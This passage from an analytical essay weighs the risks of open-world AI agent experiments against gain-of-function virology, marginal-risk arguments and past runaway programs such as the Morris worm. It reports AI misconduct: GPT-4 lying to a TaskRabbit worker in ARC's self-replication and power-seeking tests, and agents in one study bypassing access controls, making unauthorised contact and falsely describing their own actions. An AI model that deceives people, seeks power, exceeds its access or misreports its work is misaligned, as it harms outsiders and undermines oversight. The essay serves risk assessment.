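The multiplication is also valid only if the precautions work independently, but several of them depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, even the strictest quarantine can't cut the average risk of onward spread by more than a factor of ten, and the workers who aren't quarantined don't get antiviral drugs either.

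Precautions inside a laboratory don't help if someone takes the virus out by mistake. Lipsitch and Inglesby describe three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff moved dangerous material out of containment because they thought it was harmless.

They also point out that when a model gives an extremely low probability, the chance that the model is wrong may matter far more than its estimate. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that Fouchier has overlooked something and the true risk is 0.1% a year. That possibility alone adds one in a million to the annual risk, about 30,000 times his estimate.

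Some of Fouchier's other arguments are stronger. He noted that no release had been recorded in a century of influenza research, though some people blame a laboratory for an epidemic in 1977. Natural pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, so he thought the next pandemic was far more likely to have a natural origin. He was also right, as his critics accepted, that a well-equipped laboratory should have fewer accidents than an average one.

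In 2011 Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". His later claim that it was probably less dangerous to people weakens the reason for making it. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that only a quarter of the strains from such experiments are dangerous to humans. The risk would then fall by three quarters, but health officials who relied on the results would be responding to a relatively harmless strain three times out of four.

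A later analysis by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific was much closer to the critics' estimates. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the analysis put the annual chance that an accident in this kind of US research would cause a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. That range covers the whole country, so it suggests a lower risk per laboratory than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate. But even if the risk were divided among a hundred laboratories, the lowest figure for each would be thousands of times Fouchier's.

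Lipsitch and Inglesby make the stronger argument about method, but the top of their range is 700 times the bottom, which is too wide to settle much. Contagion made the stakes so high for both sides. Without spread, a 0.2% chance per laboratory-year of infecting one worker with a virus that kills 60% of the people it infects would mean about one death every 800 laboratory-years.

### The term in AI

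In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2023) defended his work on training language models with human feedback. In the discussion that followed, a reader objected to safety research that deliberately produces small examples of dangerous behaviour, because people had used the same arguments to defend gain-of-function work. Christiano replied that many of these examples couldn't cause anything like a laboratory leak. He argued that researchers can watch a weak model get the better of a weak overseer without bringing a real takeover any closer. He did see real risks in training models on tasks close to dangerous ones to find out how near they were to dangerous abilities. He wanted that work to be subject to cost-benefit analysis and outside oversight, because people tend to underestimate the risks of their own work.

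Two months later, the group that had tested whether GPT-4 could gain resources and copy itself called such work "gain-of-function-like". The group expected the risk to matter more as models got smarter, and if it began retraining them.

The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* suggests that "gain-of-function" should cover abilities "no sane person wants" an AI to have. This definition doesn't work very well because many dangerous abilities are also useful. For example, companies want models that find security flaws so that they can fix those flaws. A better starting point is one commenter's reply that all technology gives matter new functions and that what counts is how dangerous the function is.

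*Is there a case for AI gain-of-function research?* argues that AI carries a greater risk of misuse than biology but a smaller risk of accidents. It gives the example of researchers training a harmful component, and argues that there is no obvious way for the component to end up in another system unless someone puts it there. That may be right about a file on a disk, but a running agent can leave by itself. For example, nobody at OpenAI deliberately released the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

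The US government's gain-of-function rules don't cover AI agents. The 2026 policy exempts purely computational research, even when it designs new forms of biological agents, unless a country or organisation of concern takes part. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) explains that the policy calls for monitoring AI but does not ban it. The policy treats AI as a tool that might help biologists make something dangerous, and does not address an AI agent with an email account.

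### Three kinds of AI experiment

Whether gain-of-function research is the right comparison depends on what the researchers do with the model. They can run a released model on the open internet, as Sage does in the AI Village. They can switch off its safeguards, as the UK's AI Security Institute has done with the filters that block dangerous hacking. Or they can train it to be more dangerous. The table's entries are judgments about typical cases, based on the assumption that the model in the first two columns runs on its developer's servers.

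| | Contagious H5N1 | Released model in the open | Safeguards switched off | Trained to be dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the experiment create the danger? | Yes | Mostly no | Partly | Yes |
| Can it spread by itself? | Yes, if it is contagious among people | Not easily | Not easily, but it may break into other systems | Possibly, if the model can copy its own files |
| Can anyone recall it? | Not after it has spread | The agent, but not what it has done | The agent, but not what it has done | Not after the files leak |
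| Could safer methods answer the question? | Often, according to critics | Often, but not if it concerns strangers | Usually | Often, with a weaker model |
| Who bears the risk? | Everyone | People the agent contacts | Owners of systems it can attack | Potentially everyone |

Even with H5N1, it wasn't entirely clear whether the research created a danger or revealed one. Fouchier's mutations all existed in nature, though not all in the same strain, which suggested that the virus might already have been evolving towards contagion. But as far as anyone knew, no virus had combined them until he made one.

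Anyone can pay to use most of the Village's models. Sage gives them months of memory, accounts and contact with other agents, which may together produce behaviour nobody has seen before, but this doesn't make the underlying model more capable. The company that trains the model is responsible for the gain in function. Sage is closer to a scientist studying a strain already in circulation, and the 2014 pause didn't cover such studies unless they seemed likely to make the virus more dangerous.

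Switching off safeguards is harder to classify. The model already had the ability, but customers couldn't use it, so during the test the researchers are running something more dangerous than the product on sale. Training a model to be dangerous resembles the H5N1 experiments most closely, because it leaves behind a new model that someone could steal.

**Spreading.** An email from one of the Village's agents doesn't copy itself as a pathogen does. Even a very capable agent needs computers to run on, and if it uses a company's model over the internet, it can't copy that model to another computer. The harm is therefore roughly limited to what the agent can reach while it runs. In Lipsitch and Inglesby's worst case, one sick worker starts a chain of infection that kills more than a billion people.

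This could change. The Morris worm of 1988 showed that a program needs no intelligence to copy itself across the internet, and an agent built on an open-weight model could in principle copy both itself and the model to other machines. Running Village agents on their own hardware, as Kokotajlo wishes, would therefore bring the project much closer to virology than giving them email accounts did.

Sage can stop the program that runs its agents, but nobody can stop an epidemic that way. Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, such as Ash's false accusation in *Agents of Chaos*. Like Fouchier's quarantine, it also works only if someone notices the problem in time, and Sage didn't notice the 300 emails in time.

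The Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of medical research ethics, allows experiments that endanger life only when safer means can't bring the same benefits. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) applied that test to the influenza studies. Lipsitch and Inglesby added that funders who turn down a risky experiment can usually spend the same money on other research.

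Lipsitch and Inglesby observe that safer research can also produce surprises, so the hope of a surprise is no reason to prefer dangerous research. This is a problem for supporters of the Village, which Kokotajlo valued partly for discoveries that nobody could predict. They need to explain why the surprises they want would appear only when agents interact with strangers. That is easy for a question about Apple's app approval, but hard for most questions about how agents deceive or help one another.

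Open-world experiments have one advantage over the influenza studies, which used ferrets as a substitute for people. Even a successful ferret experiment left open whether H5N1 could spread efficiently among humans. When an agent emails a real charity, researchers see directly how that charity responds, though not how other charities would.

People on every continent would have suffered from an H5N1 pandemic, and very few of them had any say in the research. An agent's mistakes usually affect far fewer people, but those people have no more say in the experiment. In both cases, the people who decide whether to run the experiment also want it to go ahead. Fouchier, who estimated the safety of his own laboratory, did this kind of research and received grants for it, which he disclosed. Sage is in a similar position with the Village.

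The 2026 policy is meant to address this conflict of interest. Scientists first judge whether their own project falls under the rules, and a committee of at least five experts at their institution examines the doubtful cases. The independent national body then makes a recommendation to the funder. It can also check up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists said the rules didn't apply. An agent experiment at a charity goes through none of these steps.

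### What AI researchers can borrow

A narrow definition is the most useful thing to borrow from the gain-of-function debate. Lipsitch and Inglesby disliked the term "gain of function" because it also covers harmless techniques, and the 2026 policy defines dangerous work by its likely outcomes. A rule for agents could likewise cover any experiment with a substantial risk that an agent will break into outside systems, copy itself onto them or escape monitoring, if serious harm could follow. Because the rule depends on risk, it would apply even to researchers who don't want any of this to happen. It would cover a hacking test on a badly isolated network, but not Christiano's weak models. It also wouldn't cover the Village's thank-you emails, so another rule would have to protect people like Rob Pike.

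The duty to stop and report within 24 hours would also transfer well. It would have required Sage to act on the unsolicited email much sooner than it did, without anyone having to calculate a probability.

AI researchers can learn from the dispute over the estimates to be suspicious of long chains of safeguards. A team might claim that its filter stops 99% of attacks, its monitor catches 99% of the rest and its network blocks 99% of what remains, so that only one attack in a million succeeds. If a single mistake in the set-up can disable all three, the chance of that mistake is a better guide to the risk. It would be worth asking someone outside the team to look for such a mistake.

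A permanent ban on all open-world experiments with AI agents would be much harder to justify than a pause. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted to pause gain-of-function experiments until someone had properly assessed the risks, and they expected that some might then resume. They opposed making bird flu more contagious because a single accident could kill millions. Agents on the open internet don't pose a comparable danger while they depend on a company's servers and can't copy themselves. The case for a ban is stronger for a capable model that researchers have trained to attack or to spread, particularly if they connect it to the internet.

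Biological regulation moves too slowly for AI. Almost 15 months passed between the 2025 executive order and the policy it called for. METR estimates that leading models' time horizons grew about 16-fold in less time than that. The earlier pauses also lasted much longer than planned, so a short pause on agent experiments would need both an end date and a fixed condition for ending it.

Enforcement would also need a different source of pressure. The US government can influence virologists because it funds much of their work, but a project as cheap as the Village doesn't need federal money. A virologist who already has a sample can continue without anyone's permission, whereas Sage depends on AI companies for access to models. Those companies could require a safety plan from anyone running agents among the public, and cut off projects that ignored it. They would have little power over experiments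 on open-weight models, which would also make it easiest for an agent to copy itself elsewhere.

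## Whether research adds to the risk of commercial deployment

Most of the models in the AI Village are also sold commercially, and customers can connect them to a bank account or a company's records. Researchers can therefore argue that a few more agents on the internet add little marginal risk, which is the risk an activity adds to what would exist without it. This argument works well for some experiments and badly for others, partly because people can choose the comparison that suits them.

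### Measuring what an activity adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess the marginal risk of open-weight models. They thought studies of misuse often proved too little. For example, a study might show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but people could already find that information online.

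Their six-step framework deals only with people who misuse models on purpose, so the table adapts it to the emails that the Village's agents sent in late 2025.

| Step | The Village's emails |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Agents send false claims to charities and journalists |
| Describe the existing risk | Spammers and other people's agents already send unwanted messages |
| Describe the existing defences | Spam filters, and recipients who check claims |
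| Look for evidence of added risk | A few dozen of about 300 emails arrived |
| Ask how easily people could defend against it | Easily, since staff can review each message |
| State the uncertainties | Better agents may find more working addresses |

On this assessment, the campaign made an existing nuisance slightly worse, and Sage could fix its own part of the problem cheaply.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework, however, they found that open models added considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people, though little from automated searches for software flaws. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six incomplete. They expected the risks to change as models and defences improved.

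They say the framework can't weigh benefits against risks and covers only known risks. The second limit is serious for open-world experiments, which Kokotajlo and others support largely because they hope to find behaviour nobody has thought of. Researchers can't work out the marginal risk of a surprise in advance. The framework also leaves out scenarios in which AI systems take control from people, which were the main concern in the first well-known test of this kind.

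### ARC's tests of GPT-4

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC wanted to know whether the model could copy itself to new servers and acquire the money and computing power to keep running.

The researchers told GPT-4 that it was on a cloud server and could run code, browse the web and hand tasks to new copies of itself. They gave it the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. GPT-4 wrote plans, and the researchers judged whether these could work. GPT-4 then attempted individual tasks from the plans, such as using a cryptocurrency wallet to rent a server and set it up.

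A researcher went through the tasks with the model one action at a time and could step in before anything unsafe happened. When GPT-4 sent a phishing email, the target was either an ARC employee playing a part or someone who had agreed to let the model try to steal their password. For some illegal or dangerous steps, the researchers made up the result. For example, they might tell GPT-4 that it had stolen someone's identity and then see whether it could sensibly continue.

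In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a 2023 interview about the tests she led, Barnes says the team had no good way to connect the model to the web, so a person acted as its browser. That person followed GPT-4's instructions on where to click and described what appeared. The researchers also corrected some of the model's mistakes to learn what it might be able to do after further training.

To get past a CAPTCHA, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The worker was outside the team and had not agreed to take part in the experiment. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it shouldn't admit that it was and claimed to have a vision impairment. A researcher was pasting the model's messages into the chat and would have taken over if one had seemed likely to upset the worker.

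This episode became famous as an example of a machine scheming by itself, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that the researchers had provided the TaskRabbit account and explicitly suggested hiring someone. It also says the model worked in "a tightly constrained sandbox", which is only partly right, because the model lied to a real worker.

GPT-4 did badly. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the versions ARC tested were ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources.

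Some people were alarmed that ARC had run the experiment. One critic accepted that GPT-4 was harmless but called the test a terrible precedent, because running it on a dangerous model could be catastrophic. An ARC researcher, who described such work as "gain-of-function-like", replied that the test was much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than deploying GPT-4, let alone training GPT-5. The researcher thought that underestimating models was a greater danger than an accident during a test, and that careful management could make the risk of an accident tiny by comparison.

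This was a strong argument in March 2023, because OpenAI was about to offer the model to the public, whereas ARC's staff were watching every step. The researcher also limited the claim to the details of that test and that release, so it doesn't automatically apply to later experiments. One defender of ARC made a weaker argument, that a model able to manipulate ARC's staff had already had the chance to manipulate thousands of less careful people elsewhere. It is weaker because those people had probably not given the model a server and told it to seek power.

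Even a test that is much safer than deployment is an extra risk, unless its results make something else safer. In terms of risk alone, the test is worthwhile if:

*risk of the test < risk of deployment × share of that risk which the results remove*

Suppose a test has one-thousandth of the risk of deploying the same model. The test reduces the total risk if its results cut the risk of deployment by more than 0.1%, for instance because the company adds a safeguard or delays the release. A competent evaluation could easily do that. But if no result would change anyone's plans, the test only adds risk.

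OpenAI could act on ARC's results because ARC was testing the model for it before release. Apple could likewise act when researchers warned it how cheaply a spammer could submit apps. The Village usually tests models that are already on sale, and nobody has to act on Sage's findings. They may still influence developers and the public, but it is harder to tell how much risk they remove.

### A thousand hours against five million

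The Village is tiny compared with what a large company could run. Its 27 agents worked 1,080 agent-hours a week in August 2026. If a company kept 30,000 agents running day and night, they would work about 5 million hours a week, roughly 4,700 times as many. The 30,000 is an assumption, but even 300 such agents would work about 47 times as many hours as the Village's.

This comparison is fairly convincing for ordinary mistakes. If the company's agents sent unwanted emails at the same hourly rate as the Village's, closing the Village would prevent about one such email in every 4,700, so it would be more effective to start with the company.

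But the Village's share of the hours equals its share of the risk only if an hour of research is as dangerous as an hour of commercial work. If an hour of research were 100 times as dangerous, the Village would account for about 2% of the combined risk, and at 4,700 times it would account for half.

There are good reasons to think an hour of research is riskier than an hour of commercial use. Researchers may set open-ended goals, switch off a model's safety filters or use a model that no customer has tried. A business that uses an agent to send invoices will probably notice a mistake when customers complain, while researchers may have no customers and may want to see how far the agent will go. Commercial agents are riskier in other ways, since their users often give them money, private data and access to important systems.

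The Village has only some of the features that make research risky. It has open-ended goals and no customers, but it uses released models with their cybersecurity safeguards on. In OpenAI's July 2026 test, by contrast, those safeguards were sometimes off and many tasks were impossible. Even if all 1,200 agents in that test had run for a full week, they would have worked about 200,000 hours, or 4% of the imaginary company's total. Yet they attacked Hugging Face, while the UK's AI Security Institute has said it saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

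This suggests that a few tests can account for a large share of the most serious risk. The evidence isn't conclusive, because evaluators probably read their agents' logs more closely than most customers do and so find more of what goes wrong. But it is enough to show that a small experiment isn't necessarily safe.

Barnes accepted a limit of this kind in 2023. She said she would be less concerned about a test if other people were doing more dangerous things with the same models, partly because this would suggest that the risk was lower than her team had thought. But she added that in some cases ARC might be "the main people fine-tuning for nefariousness", training models to behave badly when hardly anyone else was. In those cases, commercial deployment would not be a useful comparison.

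Her solution was to study a harmless behaviour with the same structure. To test whether safety training removes hidden deception, for instance, researchers could train a model to make snide remarks in its private reasoning and then see whether safety training removes those. She also said her team was setting up an oversight board that would have to approve its experiments, in case the team's excitement about the models affected its judgement.

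If thousands of companies use a model and report no trouble, that is some evidence that it is safe to use as they do. But it is little evidence that the same model is safe with its filters off, and the companies might have had problems they didn't notice.

### When the comparison moves

Marginal risk is measured relative to a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several that AI companies could use, including what people can do without AI, the models available in an earlier year, and a competitor's current model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues think marginal risk is a sensible idea in general, but they are worried about the comparison with competitors. They point out that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its precautions because a competitor had caused more deaths. At least six of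 the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to the comparison with competitors, explicitly or implicitly.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available. Each new model may seem safe enough against a post-AI baseline even as the total risk becomes unacceptable. Researchers who compare their experiment with commercial deployment are using a post-AI baseline.

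This can happen inside a single project. Suppose Sage accepts each new model in the Village if it raises the risk by no more than 10% over the current line-up. After 24 additions, the risk could be almost ten times what it was at the start, although no single decision looked reckless. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* adds that anyone who finds a step too large can take smaller ones. Sage could avoid this build-up by comparing every new line-up with the Village of April 2025, or by setting a fixed limit on total risk.

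*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies include their competitors' future systems in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Researchers could do the same if every group assumed that another was about to run the same experiment anyway.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. A project's share of the total risk isn't enough to judge it by, since a tiny share of a huge risk can still be a lot. Suppose, to use invented damage figures, that commercial agents had a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. A project with 0.02% of that risk would have an expected cost of $200,000 a year, which is more than the Village cost to run at its June 2026 rate of about $120,000 a year.

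An absolute figure also fits better with how other industries manage safety. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes risk management as a process that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm to an acceptable level. Someone has to decide what that level is, and a comparison with a more dangerous activity doesn't settle it. But nobody has good absolute figures for AI agents, and Williams and colleagues note that differences in risk are usually easier to measure.

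### Agents on ordinary errands

Comparing research with commercial deployment also requires some idea of how much harm commercial agents do. The best recent measurements come from tests of commercial and open-source agents, which show what can go wrong but not how often it does in everyday use.

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine tasks, such as summarising a file or finding something on a web page, and then simulated a common error, such as a missing file or a page that would not load. Nobody tried to trick the agents. They ran in programs such as OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Magentic-One, and some had full access to the computer's files and commands. The researchers argue that many people set up agents this way.

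In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error, an agent took, attempted or planned at least one action that the study rated as a medium or severe safety problem. These actions included getting around access controls, scanning for private information and making false claims about what it had done. In half of these runs, the agent didn't report the unsafe behaviour to the user. This weakens the argument that commercial use is safer because a customer would notice the damage.

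Some GPT-5 agents in the study also tried to contact other people without authorisation. They were looking for a file on a researcher's website and got a "page not found" error, and unauthorised outreach followed in 113 of 480 runs. The rate depended heavily on the scaffold, the program used to run the agent. It was 0 in 120 runs with Claw Code and 65 in 120 with the HAL Generalist Agent. The email tool only simulated sending, so nobody received the messages.

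The overall figure of 65% would be a poor estimate of how often agents cause trouble at work, because the researchers put an error in every one of those runs and used language models for much of the grading. The result still matters because missing files and broken links are common, and such errors can lead an agent to go outside its task even when its goal is ordinary and its safety filters are in place.

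In one of the team's early trial runs, an agent running GPT-5.2 couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website, so it guessed at other addresses, searched the Internet Archive's old copies and found the researcher's GitHub account. It then downloaded every text file there. One contained a safety test with requests for instructions on making a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the team's account, and the university's administration and campus security eventually became involved.

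It is hard to say whether research caused that incident. The team had set up the error, but any customer could have asked the same agent for a file that didn't exist. The experiment probably made the problem more visible than it would have been in an office. It also led to a safer design, with copies of the researchers' websites running inside the team's own test environment, though the agents could still reach the rest of the internet.

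There is less evidence about agents already in use. Jha and colleagues call it anecdotal, though they think it shows similar behaviour happening "with troubling regularity". For example, the iLands agents, which ran on a commercial platform, begged strangers for help. The Village's agents had done roughly the same to charities.

Open-source agents are even harder to count. Anyone can install OpenClaw, the program behind *Agents of Chaos*, and give it a mailbox. A private owner's agent could then spread a false accusation as Ash did, and no research team would publish the logs. Kapoor and colleagues point out that if the owner also runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the model's developer can't, by default, see what it does.

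So commercial and private agents probably do more harm in total than the Village, because there are so many more of them. But nobody can calculate a reliable ratio from this evidence, and the unnoticed harm could be large. Researchers who claim that their experiment adds almost nothing to the risk of commercial deployment are comparing the fairly well-documented risk of their experiment with a commercial risk that nobody has measured.

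### Whether other people's risks are an excuse

Even a correct comparison with commercial deployment might not justify an experiment. *marginal risk is bs* describes an imaginary biology laboratory with such bad security that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is just as careless wouldn't make the staff's own work acceptable. The post concedes that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but probably not for putting everyone's lives at risk.

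Oddly, an experiment adds less risk when other people's activities are more dangerous. Suppose an experiment has a 1% chance of causing some catastrophe, and other people's activities independently have a 10% chance of causing the same one. The experiment adds 0.9 percentage points to the total risk. If other people's activities have a 90% chance of causing it, the experiment adds only 0.1 points, because the catastrophe would probably happen anyway. The experiment's marginal risk is then one-ninth as large, even though the researchers' conduct is the same.

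A commenter on the post gives an extreme example in which three developers are trying to build a superhuman AI. Each has an 80% chance of succeeding, and whichever builds it first has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is about 89%. Without the third developer it would be about 86%, so that developer adds less than 3 points, although any of the three could destroy the world. The commenter agreed that this calculation leaves out possible cooperation between the developers, and that adding another developer makes cooperation harder.

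Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who developed a fatal cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at that mine. Some courts would still hold every operator liable for failing to protect its workers.

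Most harm from open-world experiments is simpler than this, because it adds to the harm from other sources. Rob Pike had to deal with the Village's email whether or not he had received ten others that morning, and the others may have made one more even less welcome. Likewise, OpenAI was about to release GPT-4 to millions of people, but the TaskRabbit worker the model lied to was deceived all the same.

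The comparison is much more useful for setting priorities. A regulator with one inspector should probably visit the company with 30,000 agents before Sage. The comparison is also a fair reply to anyone who wants to ban research while leaving companies free to do the same things. If Sage must approve emails to strangers, a platform like iLands should have to as well. The rule should depend on what an agent can do to outsiders, regardless of who runs it.

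Commercial deployment strengthens the case for research because the more agents companies release, the more useful it is to know how they fail. Barnes made this argument when she said that other people's risky behaviour made testing more important. The added benefit can justify somewhat more risk from a test whose results people will use. But it doesn't reduce the harm to the people the test affects, and it can't justify exposing strangers to risk if researchers could learn the same thing in a sandbox.

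## Earlier computing experiments that escaped their bounds

A sandbox protects strangers only if it holds, and researchers have misjudged their own limits before. Long before anyone connected a language model to a web browser, people were releasing programs onto shared networks, and some of those programs did things their makers thought they had ruled out. Four cases are useful here because people recorded what went wrong. (The Minnesota and Zurich studies don't belong with them, since they ran roughly as planned.)

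### Xerox's overnight worm

In the late 1970s, the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) had more than 100 computers on one network, and many were idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (1982) describes Shoch and Hupp's attempt to use the idle machines for shared tasks. Their "worm" was a program made up of segments, each running on a different computer. The segments exchanged status reports, and if one stopped reporting, the others found an idle machine and copied the program onto it.

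Shoch and Hupp built several limits into their worms. Each worm had a target number of machines. It could use only computers that reported themselves idle and accepted a request to restart over the network. It also lacked the software for writing to a disk, so it couldn't damage the files of a colleague who had left a disk in the drive. A special message would stop every worm on the network.

One night the researchers left a small worm running on a few machines, and in the morning they found that dozens of computers had crashed. When they restarted one, the worm soon loaded itself onto it and crashed it again. They suspected, but never confirmed, that a copy of the program had become corrupted and crashed whenever it started. The worm was supposed to stop growing at a set number of machines, but it counted only those where its program was running properly. Crashed machines did not count,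 so it stayed below its target and kept taking more.

The worms harmed colleagues by leaving their computers useless until someone restarted them. Shoch and Hupp couldn't switch off every machine by hand because some were in locked rooms, so they sent the stop message. All the worms stopped at once, leaving about 100 dead computers around the building. Shoch and Hupp knew of no case in which a worm had tried to write to anyone's disk.

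They then made the segments exchange more information. A segment that repeatedly failed to receive messages from the others would treat itself as the source of the fault and shut down. A separate "worm watcher" program monitored the network, kept a log and could shrink or stop any worm that grew too large. After this early test period, the worms ran without trouble until someone deliberately stopped them, and one ran for over a month.

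The researchers also found that a worm could exceed its size limit even when no copy was corrupted. If the network connection between a worm's two segments breaks, each segment treats the other as dead and starts a replacement. When the connection returns, the worm has four segments instead of two.

### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a far more damaging worm on 2 November 1988. It copied itself between computers on the internet by exploiting software flaws and guessing passwords. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, he wanted to show how poor network security was.

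His motive is less certain than that suggests. Morris declined to speak to a commission that Cornell set up, and The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus* reports that the commission's members could only speculate, and thought he might have had no explicit purpose. He also released the worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide its origin, so if the worm was an experiment, it was a very irresponsible one.

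Morris tried to keep the worm from overloading computers. Before copying itself onto a machine, it checked whether another copy was already there. He worried that administrators would protect their machines by falsely reporting a copy, so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a copy was reported. He also relied on people restarting their computers every week or two, which would clear out any copies that had built up.

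These limits could work only if the checks were fairly rare, and Morris badly underestimated how often they would happen. Suppose each copy checked every other machine on its network once a day. On a network of eight machines, each machine would receive seven checks a day and gain one extra copy. On a network of 71, each would gain ten. The extra copies would then send out checks too, so the number of copies would grow even faster.

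The check was also faulty. Eichin and Rochlis (1989) found in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that when several copies reached a machine within a few seconds of one another, some could escape all later checks. The check could time out on a slow computer, and every extra copy made the computer slower. Even a copy that was set to quit first went through a long list of tasks.

McIlroy (2017), in *Having been stupid, to deleterious effect of others, I can't find it*, remarked that testing the Morris worm on an isolated network would have "proved" it safe, because activity would have died down once every machine had a copy. He may have overestimated the worm's check for existing copies, since the one-in-seven rule would have produced extra copies on any network. But a test of a few hours on eight machines might well have shown nothing wrong.

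The worm slowed or crashed computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. It did no permanent damage, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. The main cost was staff time. The appeals court put the cost at $200 to more than $53,000 per site, though Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated its own cost at $100,000, according to GAO.

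The press reported that the worm had infected about 6,000 computers, but nobody had counted them. GAO traces the figure to an estimate that the worm had reached 10% of MIT's machines. Someone apparently applied that percentage to the whole internet of about 60,000 computers, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who asked users across the network thought the number was between 1,000 and 3,000.

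Morris soon saw that the worm was spreading too fast, but he had no way to stop it. He and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the clogged network delivered the message too late, so programmers at several universities analyzed the worm's code themselves. According to Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident*, Berkeley published its first countermeasures within 12 hours of the worm's discovery.

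Many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the instructions. Others shut down their email, which Eichin and Rochlis call a serious mistake because it delayed some critical messages by up to twenty hours while the worm could still spread by other routes. It took two days to clear most sites.

A jury convicted Morris of computer fraud. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He appealed, arguing that prosecutors should have had to prove that he intended to cause harm. The court disagreed and held that prosecutors only had to prove that he intended to access the computers without authorisation.

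During the outbreak, users did not know whom to tell. Later that month, the US Defense Department's research agency founded the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University to organise the response to such emergencies. The center began with five staff and more than 100 specialists on call. It could recommend action but not order it.

### A valid message that broke other people's routers

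The internet consists of separate networks, whose routers exchange announcements about which addresses they can reach. In 2010, researchers at Duke University were designing a more secure version of this system. They wanted to attach certificates to the announcements in an optional field, which older routers should pass along even if they don't recognise its contents. To test this, they asked RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and nearby regions, to send out such an announcement.

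The precautions were sensible. Romijn explains in *RIPE NCC and Duke University BGP Experiment* that staff checked the researchers' software for security and protocol problems. They also sent the announcement through a second copy of RIPE NCC's routing program, which would have revealed any breach of protocol rules before the announcement reached the internet. The experiment used a single block of addresses and was planned to last less than half an hour.

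The experiment began at 08:41 on 27 August. The announcement followed the rules, but nobody had ever sent one like it across the internet. Some models of Cisco router corrupted it and passed it on. Neighbouring routers detected the corruption and, as a precaution, dropped their connections to the routers that had sent it. The second copy of RIPE NCC's program could not have revealed this fault, because it tested whether the announcement was valid, not how Cisco's routers would handle it.

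At the worst point, routes to 1.4% of the internet's address blocks were unstable, compared with less than 0.1% on a normal day. Another 0.5% became completely unreachable for a time. A reader commented under Romijn's article that traffic had fallen by 10–20% at two large exchange points. A respondent, apparently from RIPE NCC, confirmed a drop in Amsterdam but said it was impossible to tell whether the traffic had stopped or taken another route.

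RIPE NCC ended the announcement at 09:08, as planned. Robachevsky (2010) says in a notice to members, *RIPE Labs article on the Duke/RIPE NCC BGP experiment*, that staff discovered the trouble shortly afterwards. The experiment therefore ended on schedule, before anyone in charge knew it needed stopping. Most routes recovered within about 20 minutes.

Cisco issued a warning the same day and repaired its software. A month later, RIPE NCC's *Experimental RIS Announcements* (2010) stated that the organisation had changed its procedures to announce such experiments in advance. Romijn also promised full assessments of their possible impact.

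Several readers who commented on the article blamed Cisco, and one said the problems were not foreseeable. But CircleID's *House of Cards* (2010), published on the day of the incident, pointed out that an unusual announcement had caused disruption about 18 months earlier. A critic in Nextgov's *Researchers knock part of the Internet offline* (2010) accepted that the fault was Cisco's but thought the researchers should have been more careful with a live network.

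Network operators also argued about whether anyone could run such an experiment responsibly. Weimer (2010), in *Did your BGP crash today?*, thought that doing so would require so much testing beforehand that the live run would produce no new information. Another engineer, Randy Bush, objected that the experiment had not been meant to find out whether routers crashed. This is a good objection, but it also suggests that RIPE NCC could have first tested the announcement in a laboratory on routers from the main manufacturers, then used the internet only to see how far it travelled.

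### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) describes it as a research project. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (Microsoft, 2016) that his team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about the one that occurred.

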